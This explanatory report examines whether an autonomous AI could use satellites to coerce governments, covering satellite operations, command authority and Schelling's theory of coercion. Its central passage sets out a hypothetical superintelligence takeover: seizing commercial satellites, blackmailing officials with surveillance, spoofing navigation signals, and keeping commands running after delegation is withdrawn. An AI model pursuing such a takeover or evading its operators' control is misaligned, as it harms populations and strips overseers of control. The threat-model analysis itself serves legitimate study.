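# Satellites as a source of coercive power for autonomous AI systems

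## Satellites, the people who command them, and what coercion means

A satellite is a spacecraft that orbits the Earth while an operator on the ground controls it by radio. Governments and companies use satellites to broadcast positioning and timing signals, relay communications, observe the Earth and watch for missile launches. Society and the economy increasingly depend on these services, as the Secure World Foundation noted in its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, a survey of the means states are developing to attack space systems. Operators are leaving more of the work of running satellites to software.

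Together these trends raise the question of whether an autonomous system could use satellites to force a government or a population to meet its demands. An autonomous system here means software, usually an AI, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Answering the question requires some knowledge of how people run spacecraft and of the theory of threats, which strategists developed during the Cold War with nuclear weapons in mind.

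### Orbits, services and numbers

Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, which the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) defines as the region up to 2,000 km above the surface. A satellite there circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so anyone on the ground has it in view for only a few minutes at a time. Continuous service therefore requires a constellation, a group of satellites that an operator runs as one system. The thin upper atmosphere slows low satellites, and according to the tracking site Orbital Nodes, they fall back to Earth on their own within years to decades.

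Geostationary orbit lies about 35,800 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, matching the Earth's rotation, so it stays over one point and a rooftop dish can face it permanently. Most navigation satellites fly between low Earth orbit and geostationary orbit, at roughly 18,000 to 24,000 km. The breakdown below comes from azmth's *How many satellites are in orbit right now?* (2026), which draws on the public orbit catalogue CelesTrak.

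| Orbit | Altitude | Active satellites, 28 November 2026 | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth | Up to 2,000 km | 16,133 | Internet access, imaging |
| Medium Earth | Between low and geostationary | 194 | Navigation and timing |
| Geostationary | About 35,800 km | 556 | Television, communications, weather, missile warning |
| Highly elliptical | Varies along the orbit | 48 | Coverage of high latitudes |

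Navigation and timing has more hidden users than any other satellite service. Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time from an atomic clock. A receiver that picks up signals from four satellites can use the differences in arrival time to calculate its own position and correct its clock. Many users, such as phone networks, use only the time signal. The United States runs GPS, the European Union Galileo, Russia GLONASS and China BeiDou.

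Communication satellites relay television, telephone calls and internet traffic, mainly to places and vehicles that cables do not reach. Observation satellites carry cameras, radar and weather instruments. Missile-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, which can warn a government of an attack minutes in advance. Air Force Space Command's *Satellite Operations* (2014), a standing instruction to its units, lists navigation, communications, surveillance, missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions as services the US military wants from its own spacecraft.

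The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell counted 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026 (Jonathan's Space Pages, *Satellite statistics*, 2026). Of these, 11,177, or just under 65 percent, belonged to Starlink, the internet constellation of the American company SpaceX. Sixteen months earlier his count was 12,336 (Jonathan's Space Pages, *Satellite and Debris Population*, 2025), so the total has grown by about 40 percent. Other counts are lower. ESA (2026) estimated that about 15,800 satellites were still functioning in a tally updated on 2 November, and azmth counted 16,931 at the end of the month. The counts differ because they use different definitions and dates, and because there are delays in recording that a satellite has stopped working.

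About 87 percent of the active satellites in McDowell's count can manoeuvre, and the rest cannot move to avoid a collision.

The number of satellites in a fleet is a poor guide to its importance, though. The four navigation systems have 138 satellites between them, including some not yet in service, which is less than 1 percent of the total. Command of one fleet also does not bring command of another. The US Space Force operates GPS and SpaceX operates Starlink, with separate staff and control systems. Through Starlink, however, one company already has a great deal of control. Scientific American's *SpaceX now has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit*, from March 2026, put Starlink's users at 10 million or more and described SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, as able to switch the internet on and off for entire regions.

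### How an order reaches a thruster

Command authority is both the recognised power and the technical means to send a spacecraft commands that it will execute. A party can have one without the other.

*IBEX Command Approval Checklist* (Fairchild, 2020) describes the routine for firing the thrusters to turn IBEX, a NASA satellite that studies the edge of the solar system. The mission's science centre requests the manoeuvre in a file that states where the spacecraft should point and when it may turn. The operations centre has to write the commands. Its staff combine the request with a forecast of the orbit and produce a timed list of instructions.

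A checker then goes through the list and initials each entry, including whether the firing falls inside the permitted window, whether the direction in the command file matches the one in the request, and whether the spacecraft will be in the Earth's shadow within three hours of the burn. For one orbit in the summer of 2020, the checker finished on 1 June and the window for the manoeuvre opened on 28 June. NASA's *SMOC Command Requirements*, a specification for another mission's control centre, also requires ground software to check critical commands automatically and keep a permanent record of every command, with its source, its time and whether the spacecraft confirmed it.

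When a manoeuvre has gone wrong and the team needs new commands, the IBEX procedure requires the mission's operations manager, the operations centre and the science centre all to agree before anyone uploads them. But in an emergency, when the spacecraft has already drifted too far from its safe angle to the Sun with its instruments at high voltage, the operations centre notifies the manager and sends the protective commands at once.

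The file then goes to a ground station, which consists of an antenna, radios and the equipment that steers the antenna. *Ground Systems & Mission Operations*, a training presentation from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), explains that an operator may own the station or rent time on a commercial one. The owner of a rented station could refuse to transmit the commands but ordinarily has no say in their content. The file travels from the antenna to the spacecraft over the command link, a radio or laser connection that also carries back reports of the spacecraft's condition. Commands contain little data, so the link can be slow. Nordeen (1996) described a satellite that received commands at 2 kilobits per second and sent down its main science data at 25 megabits per second, more than ten thousand times as fast.

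After that, the onboard computer stores the instructions and carries them out at the set times without further approval. On IBEX, heaters warm the thruster system 55 minutes before the burn, the thrusters switch on at the set moment, and another instruction switches them off ten minutes later. The team learns the result at a scheduled radio contact. If the spacecraft is pointing more than two degrees off target, the team treats the manoeuvre as a failure and starts again.

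Military operators follow the same path, but with more formal levels of permission. Air Force Space Command called the right to direct a given satellite "satellite control authority". The centre that bought the satellite held that right through launch and the first checks in orbit, then passed it to an operational unit at a meeting or on a conference call and confirmed the transfer in writing. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) sets approval levels for tests in space with its research satellites and has a mission director and a certified crew.

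All of these permissions are handled on the ground. A satellite can check that a command has the right format and, if its designers provided for it, that the sender holds the right cryptographic key, but it cannot check that three people agreed to the command. Anyone who can produce valid commands and get access to an antenna therefore has the technical half of command authority, even without the recognised half. How an outsider or an AI might gain that ability, and what protections make this harder, are separate questions.

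IBEX is also a slow and rather old-fashioned case. Starlink satellites made about 300,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in 2025, which is more than 800 a day and nearly 40 for each satellite. Scientific American reports that they do this autonomously. A committee could not approve each one, so people approve the software and its rules in advance, and the software decides when to fire the thrusters.

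### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

Coercion means getting someone to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening harm or by inflicting harm that will stop if they comply. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He contrasted coercion with brute force, which takes or blocks something regardless of what the other side wants. An AI that cut an army's satellite links so that the army could not fight would be using brute force. If it cut the same links and offered to restore them in return for a concession, it would be using coercion, though the outage might look identical from the ground.

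Schelling wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." For the bargain to work, the victim has to understand what would satisfy the coercer and believe that providing it will end the harm. A victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. The coercer therefore needs a credible threat and a credible promise to stop, though people who think about threats tend to neglect the promise.

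Whether coercion works also depends on who feels the pain. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs terrified Londoners, but to Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work, and a few casualties were not going to change its decisions. A satellite outage could similarly make millions of people miserable while the cabinet treated it as a repair problem.

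In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling divides coercion into two forms according to who has to move first. Deterrence aims to prevent an act. A driver who parks across a lane deters others from using it, because the parked car stays where it is and the next driver has to decide whether to hit it. Compellence, a word Schelling introduced, aims to force an act. A second driver who threatens a collision to make the parked driver move has to be going too fast to stop, but must still leave the parked driver time to get out of the way.

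This makes compellence harder in several ways. It needs a deadline, because without one the victim can always wait another day. Demands such as "go back" or "cooperate" are less clear than "stop", because they leave open how far the victim must go. The coercer usually has to start doing harm to be believed, and must be able to endure the consequences of continuing until the victim yields. The coercer must also be able to stop or reverse the harm, or the victim gains nothing by complying.

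An AI that threatened to shut down a satellite constellation if anyone tried to remove it would be practising deterrence, and would succeed as long as nobody tried. Forcing a change in the law by a set date would be harder, because the government would have to act publicly and rely on the AI's promise. Reversibility also matters, since an operator can turn a signal back on but can't reassemble a shattered satellite.

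Withholding a service can work as coercion. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. According to Schelling, the French depended absolutely on those supplies, and the message brought results. He adds that such pressure is safe to use because it does not quite provoke a fight. The weaker side can also coerce. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, cites North Vietnam, which made victory require more sacrifice than the United States would accept.

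### Disruption, coercion and durable control

Command of satellites could have effects at three levels. The lowest is disruption, a temporary loss of service. A burst water main that leaves a street without water for a day causes disruption, but it involves no demand on the residents.

Coercion also requires a demand. Schelling gives the example of a landlord who wants a tenant to leave and, instead of using force, turns off the water and electricity and waits. The tenant still decides when to leave, but staying gets harder each day.

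Durable control is the ability to set terms that people keep to indefinitely because they have no practical way out. A town lives under something like it if one company owns the only well and can stop anyone from digging another. Most of the company's power comes from being able to stop the digging, because if residents could dig their own well, that power would weaken after a few weeks.

An actor can therefore be very good at disruption but unable to coerce anyone or keep durable control. Breaking a service requires access. Coercion also requires a demand the victim can meet and an assurance the victim believes. Durable control requires the ability to hold off repair, replacement and counter-attack for years.

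### Three kinds of actor

"An AI that controls satellites" can describe three different situations. In the first, the AI acts against its operators' wishes, either by breaking into the control system or by misusing access it already had. The satellites' owners are then among its opponents. They know the equipment, can call the ground stations, and will try to lock the AI out as soon as they notice.

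An AI might instead serve a small group, such as a few executives or officers. If the group includes the people whose approval the procedures require, those approvals provide no protection. But a government can arrest the group's members or threaten them in return. Such responses are less effective when no person is behind the threat. Schelling remarked that a driver cannot win a contest of nerves with an unmanned vehicle, because the vehicle has nothing to lose. Whether this applies to an AI depends on whether the AI has aims that others can frustrate.

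Finally, an AI may hold control lawfully, because an operator or a government delegated it. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) reports that the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs recommends keeping a human "in the loop" for operations where signals travel quickly. For deep-space missions, where nobody could intervene in time, the Office accepts a human "on the loop", who supervises without approving each step. Brookings reads this as support for rules that authorise AI decisions in advance within set limits, much as nuclear power stations have safety systems that act without waiting for permission. An AI with delegated control would not need to break into the system, because its commands are genuine. If it kept issuing commands after the operator withdrew the delegation, the satellites would continue to execute them until someone changed the keys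 or cut off the AI's access to the antennas.

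## Three views of how much leverage control of satellites would give

There are three main views on whether controlling satellites would let anyone coerce a government. The first is that an AI that took over enough satellites would have real leverage. The second is that it could cause plenty of disruption but would soon lose control. The third is that companies and states already have the leverage because they own the satellites, and AI matters mainly because it reduces the number of people needed to use that leverage.

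### The case for real leverage

Many activities depend on the same few spacecraft. A power station supplies one region, but a navigation constellation serves airlines, phone networks, farms, ports and armies around the world, so a single intrusion could hurt all of them. *Space governance*, an overview by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes satellites in low Earth orbit as critical infrastructure that could be unusually easy to disrupt or disable.

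Satellites are also hard to repair. Engineers cannot take one apart to see what an intruder has changed. If it cannot be recovered, the operator has to build and launch a replacement. Some satellites still operate decades after their designers expected them to stop, with equipment built when few people in the industry worried about hackers.

Satellite security is often poor. Roughly half of the data that geostationary satellites transmit is unencrypted, compared with 5 to 20 percent of web traffic. This doesn't by itself show that an outsider could take control of a satellite, since someone who can read its traffic can't necessarily send it commands. But the security gaps are slow to close. In the United States, several agencies each set some of the rules, and the European Union's proposed Space Act, which includes security requirements for operators, is unlikely to apply before 2030.

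In *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, an article on Space.com, researchers at the Estonian cybersecurity centre CR14 warn that AI systems could soon hijack satellites and make them collide with other spacecraft. Security researchers already use AI to find unknown flaws so that operators can fix them, and attackers can use it to find the same flaws. People who hold this view therefore expect that, for a time, AI will find flaws much faster than the space industry can remove them.

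Automation adds to the risk, since fewer people would be watching when a satellite received an order it should not have.

### A takeover in three phases

Suppose that AI research has accelerated sharply and produced a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. It may act on its own or under the direction of a small group. It has gained control of several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators. Some relay communications, some observe the Earth, and one or two can dock with other spacecraft. Military satellites are too well protected for the AI to control, but it could still interfere with armed forces because they rent so much commercial capacity.

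The AI has no robots, factories, vehicles, land, human agents or other resources on the ground. It can use the internet only for simple tasks connected with its satellites, such as sending a message or selling some shares, that a competent person could do in about ten minutes. It keeps its skill at hacking, persuasion and deceit. These limits are artificial, but they let us see what the satellites themselves contribute.

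The upper end of the assumed range, 3,000 satellites, is high. By McDowell's count, only 6,139 active satellites, including military ones, are outside Starlink. To command 3,000, the AI would need either part of Starlink or about half of all other active satellites.

**Quiet access.** The AI starts by hiding and watching. Its observation satellites carry cameras, radar that works through cloud and darkness, receivers that locate radio transmitters, and sensors that distinguish materials by the light they reflect. Human analysts already receive more of this data than they can process. With 500 such satellites, the AI could look at most places about every six hours, and over several months it could piece together activities that people believed were secret. It might notice troops where a government denies having any, or a yacht that an official has no obvious way to afford. It could also make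 money by trading on what it learned about ports, crops and oil stocks.

This surveillance would be incomplete. Cloud would hide about 60 percent of the Earth's surface from the cameras on any given pass, and each pixel in the best commercial images is 30 cm across on the ground. The AI could see that a car was parked outside a house but could not recognise the driver. Most of its blackmail material would be inference, which an official could deny.

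**Covert influence.** The AI now uses what it has gathered, without revealing itself. It leaks images to journalists during an election, or tips off a government about a neighbour's weapons programme. If a war starts, it gives one side the locations of targets and degrades the other side's satellite links. Leaked or published images can affect politics. Research institutes, for example, have shaped policy debates with commercial pictures of North Korean nuclear sites and of Chinese construction in the South China Sea. But the AI can't campaign or fight, so it depends on people acting on the information it gives them.

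**Open disruption.** If influence is not enough, the AI acts openly. It broadcasts false navigation signals that ground aircraft and disrupt phone networks and financial markets, and it takes over satellite television in regions with little other media. It then lifts the interference only for countries that comply. It privately sends officials its demands, along with the material it has collected on them. Once enough decision-makers are compromised or financially dependent on it, parliaments and ministries continue to operate, but the AI makes the important decisions. It never has to present itself as an enemy, and might win over more people with promises than with threats.

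In Schelling's terms, the last phase is compellence, and the AI meets several of his requirements. It has started the harm, it can state its demands, and it can stop the harm.

Much of the harm depends on the false navigation signals, though, and the AI might not be able to send them. It cannot enter military systems, including GPS, so it would have to use commercial satellites to imitate GPS signals, and most of those satellites have radios and antennas that work on other frequencies. Without false navigation signals, the AI could still cause communications outages, hijack broadcasts and use blackmail, but these would do much less harm than a widespread failure of navigation.

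### Why the AI's position would get worse with time

There is a good argument that the AI would fail even if every part of the attack worked, because once the conflict is in the open, the AI's position can only get worse, while its opponents can recover.

An AI confined to space has only the satellites it captured and can't make more, so it can't replace any that run out of fuel, break down or are lost to an attack. Even a superintelligence could do little about this, because it can't build a rocket without a factory.

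Open disruption also exposes the AI, because investigators can work out which satellites are responsible and trace the commands to particular ground stations. Operators can then switch off the stations, fix the flaw or move to backup equipment. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that in a conflict ground infrastructure is far easier to reach than satellites, and that an attacker can strike it more precisely and with less risk to third parties. A government trying to disarm the AI would have the same advantages, and in its own territory it could send the police. If that failed, some governments could jam the satellites or shoot them down.

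Unlike the AI, the people under attack have substitutes for satellites. Satellites carry less than 5 percent of the world's communications, so most countries could keep the bulk of their traffic on cables. Local atomic clocks can replace the satellite time signal for a while, and engineers can install more.

Governments would also have to tolerate the damage during repairs, and they probably could. A complete loss of GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of its daily losses from COVID-19. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government itself stopped civilian flights for days.

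The AI starts using up its satellites on the day it makes its demands, so the victims' position improves with time. The likely outcome is widespread disruption, some coercion, and temporary control in a few places.

The argument that satellites would give limited leverage works best for rich countries. In sub-Saharan Africa and the Pacific islands, most television reaches homes by satellite, and there are few undersea cables to carry other traffic. Ships, aircraft and remote settlements often have no other link. An AI could put pressure on a small island state for much longer than on the United States, though it would gain less.

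The disruption might also continue well past the first repair if a superintelligence could find new flaws as fast as operators fixed the old ones. Defenders would presumably have advanced AI of their own, and they could disconnect equipment they no longer trusted, but doing so would add to the outage.

An AI that stayed hidden would avoid many of these problems, so covert influence looks like a better strategy for it than open disruption. However, it could not make open threats. It would depend on leaks, persuasion and anonymous blackmail, and the satellites would be one of several sources of information.

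### Satellites as an addition to other means of power

An AI that could seize satellites would probably seize other systems too. If it could break into ground stations, it could probably break into power grids and phone companies, including some of the backup systems meant for recovery. If it also had factories, robots or human allies, it could defend its ground stations and perhaps launch replacement satellites, which would reduce or eliminate the asymmetry.

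Even so, the satellites might not account for much of such an AI's power. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used Maven, AI software that combines satellite images with other intelligence, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The images sped up the choice of targets, but aircraft and missiles did the damage. Military writers call this kind of help a force multiplier, which makes existing forces much more effective but is worth very little to anyone without them.

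An AI would probably gain the most from satellites by combining them with hacking and persuasion. A communications outage during an attack on the power grid would make it harder for the authorities to coordinate repairs, and months of surveillance would help the AI decide whom to approach and what to say. Other capabilities, such as the ability to build a biological weapon, would make satellites almost irrelevant.

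An AI could also gain power more slowly, through delegation. The space industry may hand control to AI earlier than most industries. An AI given that control would run the ground stations as well as the satellites, and would be able to use the operator's staff, money and launch contracts. The asymmetry argument does not cover this case, because it applies to an intruder whom everyone wants to remove.

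### The leverage belongs to the owners

The AI in the scenario lacks the staff, money, factories and rockets that the largest satellite company already has. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) calculate in *Outsourcing the final frontier* that SpaceX launched close to 80 percent of the mass sent into orbit in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2014.

They attribute the rise to the economics of reusable rockets. Reuse saves money only if the rockets fly often, and at first SpaceX had too few customers for that. It created its own demand by building Starlink, which accounted for 72 percent of its launches in 2025. Frequent launches reduce costs, lower costs allow a bigger constellation, and the constellation's revenue pays for better rockets. Competitors without reusable rockets or a comparable customer of their own fall further behind every year. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility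 gap is a governance risk*, points out that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, rely on SpaceX for launches.

The asymmetry argument would be weaker if the opponent were SpaceX, or an AI that had taken over SpaceX. Governments can replace lost satellites only if someone will launch the new ones, and in this case they would have lost most of the world's launch capacity along with the satellites.

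Marcuzzi and Terzi describe the company's position using the political economist Susan Strange's distinction between relational and structural power. Relational power, which includes coercion, is the ability to make others act against their preferences. Structural power is the ability to shape the conditions in which others act. A company with structural power seldom has to threaten anyone, because governments take its interests into account when they plan.

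Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX to the English East India Company, which was chartered in 1600 to trade in Asia and later governed territory and waged war. Edmund Burke called it "a state in the guise of a merchant." Governments were reluctant to restrain the company because they feared losing ground to rival powers, and in the 1690s nearly a quarter of members of Parliament held its shares. Britain took direct control of the company's territories only in 1858, after famine and financial crisis. Marcuzzi and Terzi think the United States faces a similar temptation to leave SpaceX unrestrained, since curbing it might slow the country in its space race with China. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station.

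The parallel with the East India Company is limited. Nobody lives in orbit for a company to conquer or tax, as Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge. The East India Company also ruled places that were months away by ship, whereas SpaceX has its main factories and launch sites in the United States, where the government can regulate or seize them. Those calling for SpaceX to be nationalised include the progressive economist Robert Reich and conservative opponents of Trump, according to *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right* (Keith, 2026). The US government could command SpaceX but has strong reasons not to try, so Terzi's complaint that governments "depend on companies they cannot command" (quoted in Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) is not quite accurate in this case.

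Governments have bought weapons from private companies for centuries without this problem, because an arms maker loses control of a weapon once the government has paid for it, whereas a satellite company keeps running the service it sells. Sharon Weinberger, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, remarked in Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) that "nobody has to call the CEO of Lockheed Martin" before bombing Iran.

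Lunić (2026), in *Who Holds the Switch?*, calls the resulting leverage "switch power" and gives four conditions for it:

- The service is central to the customer's operations, not merely helpful.
- No comparable substitute exists.
- Nobody could put a substitute into service in time.
- The provider has real discretion over access, price, coverage or conditions of use.

An AI that hijacked a constellation might meet all of these conditions for a few days, because customers would depend on the AI as they had depended on the owner. The AI would lose its discretion once the operator locked it out. The owner can keep the same discretion for years, because its control is lawful and customers keep paying for the service.

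It isn't always clear whether the company or its government is restricting a satellite service. Ukraine's links through Starlink and Starshield, SpaceX's version for government use, slowed in October 2026. Sources told Banco and Slattery (2026) that the order to limit Starshield came from inside the White House. Musk later said that SpaceX had throttled the service (CBS News, *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*). Both accounts may be true. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), companies can use such power in line with a state's interests or against them.

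A foreign government can also put pressure on the owner. Lunić notes that Chinese authorities froze the expansion of Musk's Tesla factory in Shanghai over data security concerns related to Starlink's use in Ukraine. In a crisis over Taiwan, China might therefore get what it wanted from Starlink without interfering with its satellites.

States may end up with more leverage than any company. *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, introduces a podcast discussion of whether the United States could keep its rivals out of space. SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship, the company's large new rocket, is flying. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the capability to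 dominate space but not use it.

Other satellite owners are much weaker than SpaceX. The Space Review's *Golden domes, fragile firms* describes many satellite companies as heavily indebted and at risk of ruin from sanctions or the loss of one large customer. Such a company can interrupt a service, but it may be more dependent on its customers than they are on it.

Marcuzzi and Terzi want to make governments less dependent on SpaceX without holding the company back. They suggest paying to keep a second launch provider in business, appointing a government representative to SpaceX's board, or taking a minority stake in SpaceX. Better security on the command link would not constrain an owner who already has access to it.

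### How AI could reduce the number of people involved

Companies and governments consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate. An executive who wanted to cut off a country would usually need engineers to prepare the change and operators to carry it out. Some might resign, warn a regulator or talk to the press.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then not need to win over human supporters. The leaders of an AI project could also build systems that stay secretly loyal to them after someone else deploys the systems.

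In satellite networks, part of this change has already happened for ordinary commercial reasons. Nobody could manually divide capacity among millions of users, so software does it within milliseconds. The Space Review describes a hypothetical crisis in the Middle East in which governments, aid organisations and energy companies all need bandwidth at once, and a routing system determines whose connection gets worse. Whoever sets the system's priorities has made a political decision in advance, perhaps without realising it. A system that maximised total traffic might cut off a hospital network because serving it took too much capacity. The people in charge could correct this only if they noticed and could override the software quickly enough.

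Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* reports that SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so one group now owns the rockets, Starlink, Grok and the social network X. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* adds that SpaceX is probably the only route to cheap AI computing in orbit, and suggests that this may raise concerns about the concentration of power. Owning xAI removes one safeguard, because an outside AI supplier might notice if the satellites were being misused and refuse to support it. But none of this shows that xAI's models command satellites, or that anyone plans to misuse them.

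Concentrated ownership could also make it easier for an AI to pursue its own goals. Leaders who replaced their staff with AI would lose the people most likely to notice that the AI was disobeying. If the AI turned against them, it would start with factories, launch sites and lawful command of the satellites, none of which the AI in the space-only scenario had.

### Six disputed questions

How much leverage satellites would give, and to whom, depends on six questions.

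1. **How much would stop working, and for how long?** People who expect real leverage stress how many sectors use satellites. Sceptics stress the backups, and the whole asymmetry argument depends on those backups working before governments feel they have to give in.
2. **How could an AI come to command spacecraft?** The scenario begins with the AI already in control of hundreds or thousands of satellites, which may be the hardest part. An AI that worked for the owner, or that had taken over the owner's systems, would not have to break into each fleet.
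3. **Could debris make orbit a hostage?** People can repair a ground station or restore a signal, but they can't quickly clear a crowded orbit of wreckage. A threat to create debris might therefore keep its force when an ordinary outage would not.
4. **Could governments disable the satellites?** The sceptics assume so. It would be harder against a constellation the size of Starlink, particularly if the government's own forces relied on it.
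5. **Would AI computing in orbit be harder to switch off?** An AI that runs in a data centre on Earth is within reach of the police and the power company. Moving it into orbit might change that, or might only make it dependent on a different set of ground stations and suppliers.
6. **Would disruption make anyone comply?** The victims of a long and painful outage might give in, or they might become more determined to remove whoever was responsible.

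## What stops working when satellites fail, and for how long

Some services would stop within seconds of losing their satellites, while others would carry on for months. For anyone trying to coerce a government, the useful targets are services that people badly need and can't replace before the satellites are working again.

Most of the evidence concerns satellite navigation. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the United States. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) covers the UK. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and its foreign equivalents.) Neither study estimates the economic cost of losing communication satellites, so the last three rows of this table rest on less evidence.

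| Use | What satellites supply | What fails first | Backup | How long the backup lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | Time signal for masts | Passing calls from mast to mast, then data speeds | Clock at the mast | A day or two at most US masts, less at some |
| Aviation | Position | Satellite-guided landings | Radio beacons, motion sensors, radar | Indefinitely, where beacons remain |
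| Shipping | Position and time | Automatic cranes in ports | Radar, compass and charts at sea | Indefinitely at sea; no ready substitute for the cranes |
| Finance | Time stamps for trades | Accuracy of trading records | Atomic clocks | Days to months |
| Power grids | Time signal for monitoring | Precise location of faults | Local clocks, older equipment | Days for precise work; older equipment indefinitely |
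| Farming | Position, accurate to centimetres | Automatic steering of tractors | Steering by hand | Indefinitely, with lower yields |
| Broadcasting | Television and radio channels | Reception by dish, at once | Aerials, cable, internet | Indefinitely, where they exist |
| Remote internet access | The connection itself | Everything, at once | Another satellite operator, a mobile network | Indefinitely, but many users have neither |
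| Armed forces | Position, time, communications, images | Links to drones and small units | Military satellites, radio, motion sensors | Varies; little public evidence |

### Why phone networks need microseconds

In many mobile networks, a mast transmits for a fraction of a second, then listens for phones on the same frequency. Neighbouring masts must switch at the same time, because a mast with a slow clock would still be transmitting when its neighbours started to listen, and its signal would drown out the phones. Masts also need synchronised clocks to pass a moving caller from one to another. *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems* (Lombardi, 2021) lists limits on timing error of about 1 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the main standards.

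GPS made this accuracy almost free, because a mast needs only a small antenna and a receiver. Lombardi estimates that American mobile networks contained between 350,000 and 1 million GPS-controlled clocks.

Each of these clocks keeps time with a quartz oscillator or, in more expensive models, a rubidium one. The clock continually corrects the oscillator's frequency by comparing it with the GPS signal. If the signal disappears, the oscillator runs on its own, which engineers call holdover. Some models also use the record of past corrections to predict how the oscillator will drift, and keep correcting for it.

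The error then builds up. A clock that runs fast by one part in 100 billion gains just under a microsecond a day, so it would break the strictest limits on the second day. Lombardi reports a test in which a rubidium clock stayed within 1 microsecond for about 73 hours after losing its antenna and was 5 microseconds out after about 110 hours. A caesium clock was still within 0.3 microseconds after about eight months.

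These were single clocks that had been tracking an accurate reference beforehand. A rubidium clock without that preparation can drift by tens of microseconds a day. Caesium clocks are too big and expensive, and need too much maintenance, for operators to put one at every mast. The eight-month figure therefore applies to a small number of important sites and is little guide to how long ordinary mobile phone service would last.

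The experts O'Connor and colleagues interviewed agreed that most American masts would work normally for 24 hours and that users would notice a decline after 48. Calls would drop as people moved around, video would lose frames and data would slow down. Eventually a caller would have to stand still to keep a connection. One expert expected the networks to fail completely after about two weeks, while several thought calls and texts would survive the whole month.

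O'Connor and colleagues estimated the cost of this by turning the opinions of seven people into curves and averaging them. They put the loss at $37 million on the first day and $431 million on the thirtieth, out of daily industry revenue of $552 million. Fixed lines would hardly be affected because their main clocks are better, so homes and offices with a cable connection would stay online.

Flytkjær and Sabri estimated that British mobile networks would lose nothing in a seven-day outage. An earlier version of their study had judged that the networks could withstand five days, and they assumed, without examining the sector again, that the networks could also withstand seven. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with the American experts' view unless British masts have much better clocks than American ones.

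Newer networks may be more fragile than either study assumed. The American experts thought in 2019 that few masts used the turn-taking design, but 5G uses it in its higher frequency bands. According to a comparison that O'Connor and colleagues reproduce, service on such a mast might deteriorate within three hours and fail within three days, even with a good rubidium clock. A good quartz clock with a second time signal delivered by cable could run for years. This works only if the cable signal doesn't depend on GPS, and Lombardi warns that it often does.

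Holdover also works only if the receiver detects a fault. In a study for the Norwegian government, *Samfunnsøkonomisk analyse av satellittbaserte PNT-tjenester*, Johnsen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between losing the signal and receiving a false one that looks valid. A false signal can steer a working clock to the wrong time, and the error can spread to other systems before anyone finds the cause.

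Engineers know how to fix much of this, but the fixes cost money. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of a market failure, in which firms invest too little in better timing because they bear only part of the cost of an outage.

Governments have started to build backups for satellite timing. The UK and France are setting up networks that use optical fibre and eLoran, a system of powerful ground transmitters, according to *Impact of GNSS loss to UK* (2026) by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS. The United States switched off Loran-C, an older version of eLoran, in 2010. A presidential order in February 2020 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to offer a source of time that did not depend on satellites. Six years later, NIST's pilot fibre link ran only from Maryland to Atlanta.

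Ground clocks fail too. In December 2025, NIST lost power and its emergency generators did not start. RNT Foundation's *NIST Loses Time* (2025) reports that NIST's official time slipped by 4.8 microseconds, which is more than most of the mobile standards on Lombardi's list allow. GPS was unaffected because it takes its time from the US Naval Observatory.

### Aircraft and ports

Aircraft already operate with a partial loss of GPS. Jamming and spoofing affect more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly as a side effect of military activity around Russia, Ukraine and the Middle East. Long-haul operators report interference on nearly every flight east from Europe. Pilots have seen their clocks reset and received false warnings that they were about to hit the ground, and some errors persisted long after they had left the area.

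Flights continue during GPS interference because airliners have other ways to find their position. Motion sensors track how far the aircraft has moved since its last known position, ground beacons give it a bearing, and controllers can follow it on radar. These flights are good evidence that losing GPS does not by itself ground an airline. But the interference is local, so a crew can fly out of it, whereas a worldwide outage would make every aircraft depend on the same beacons at once.

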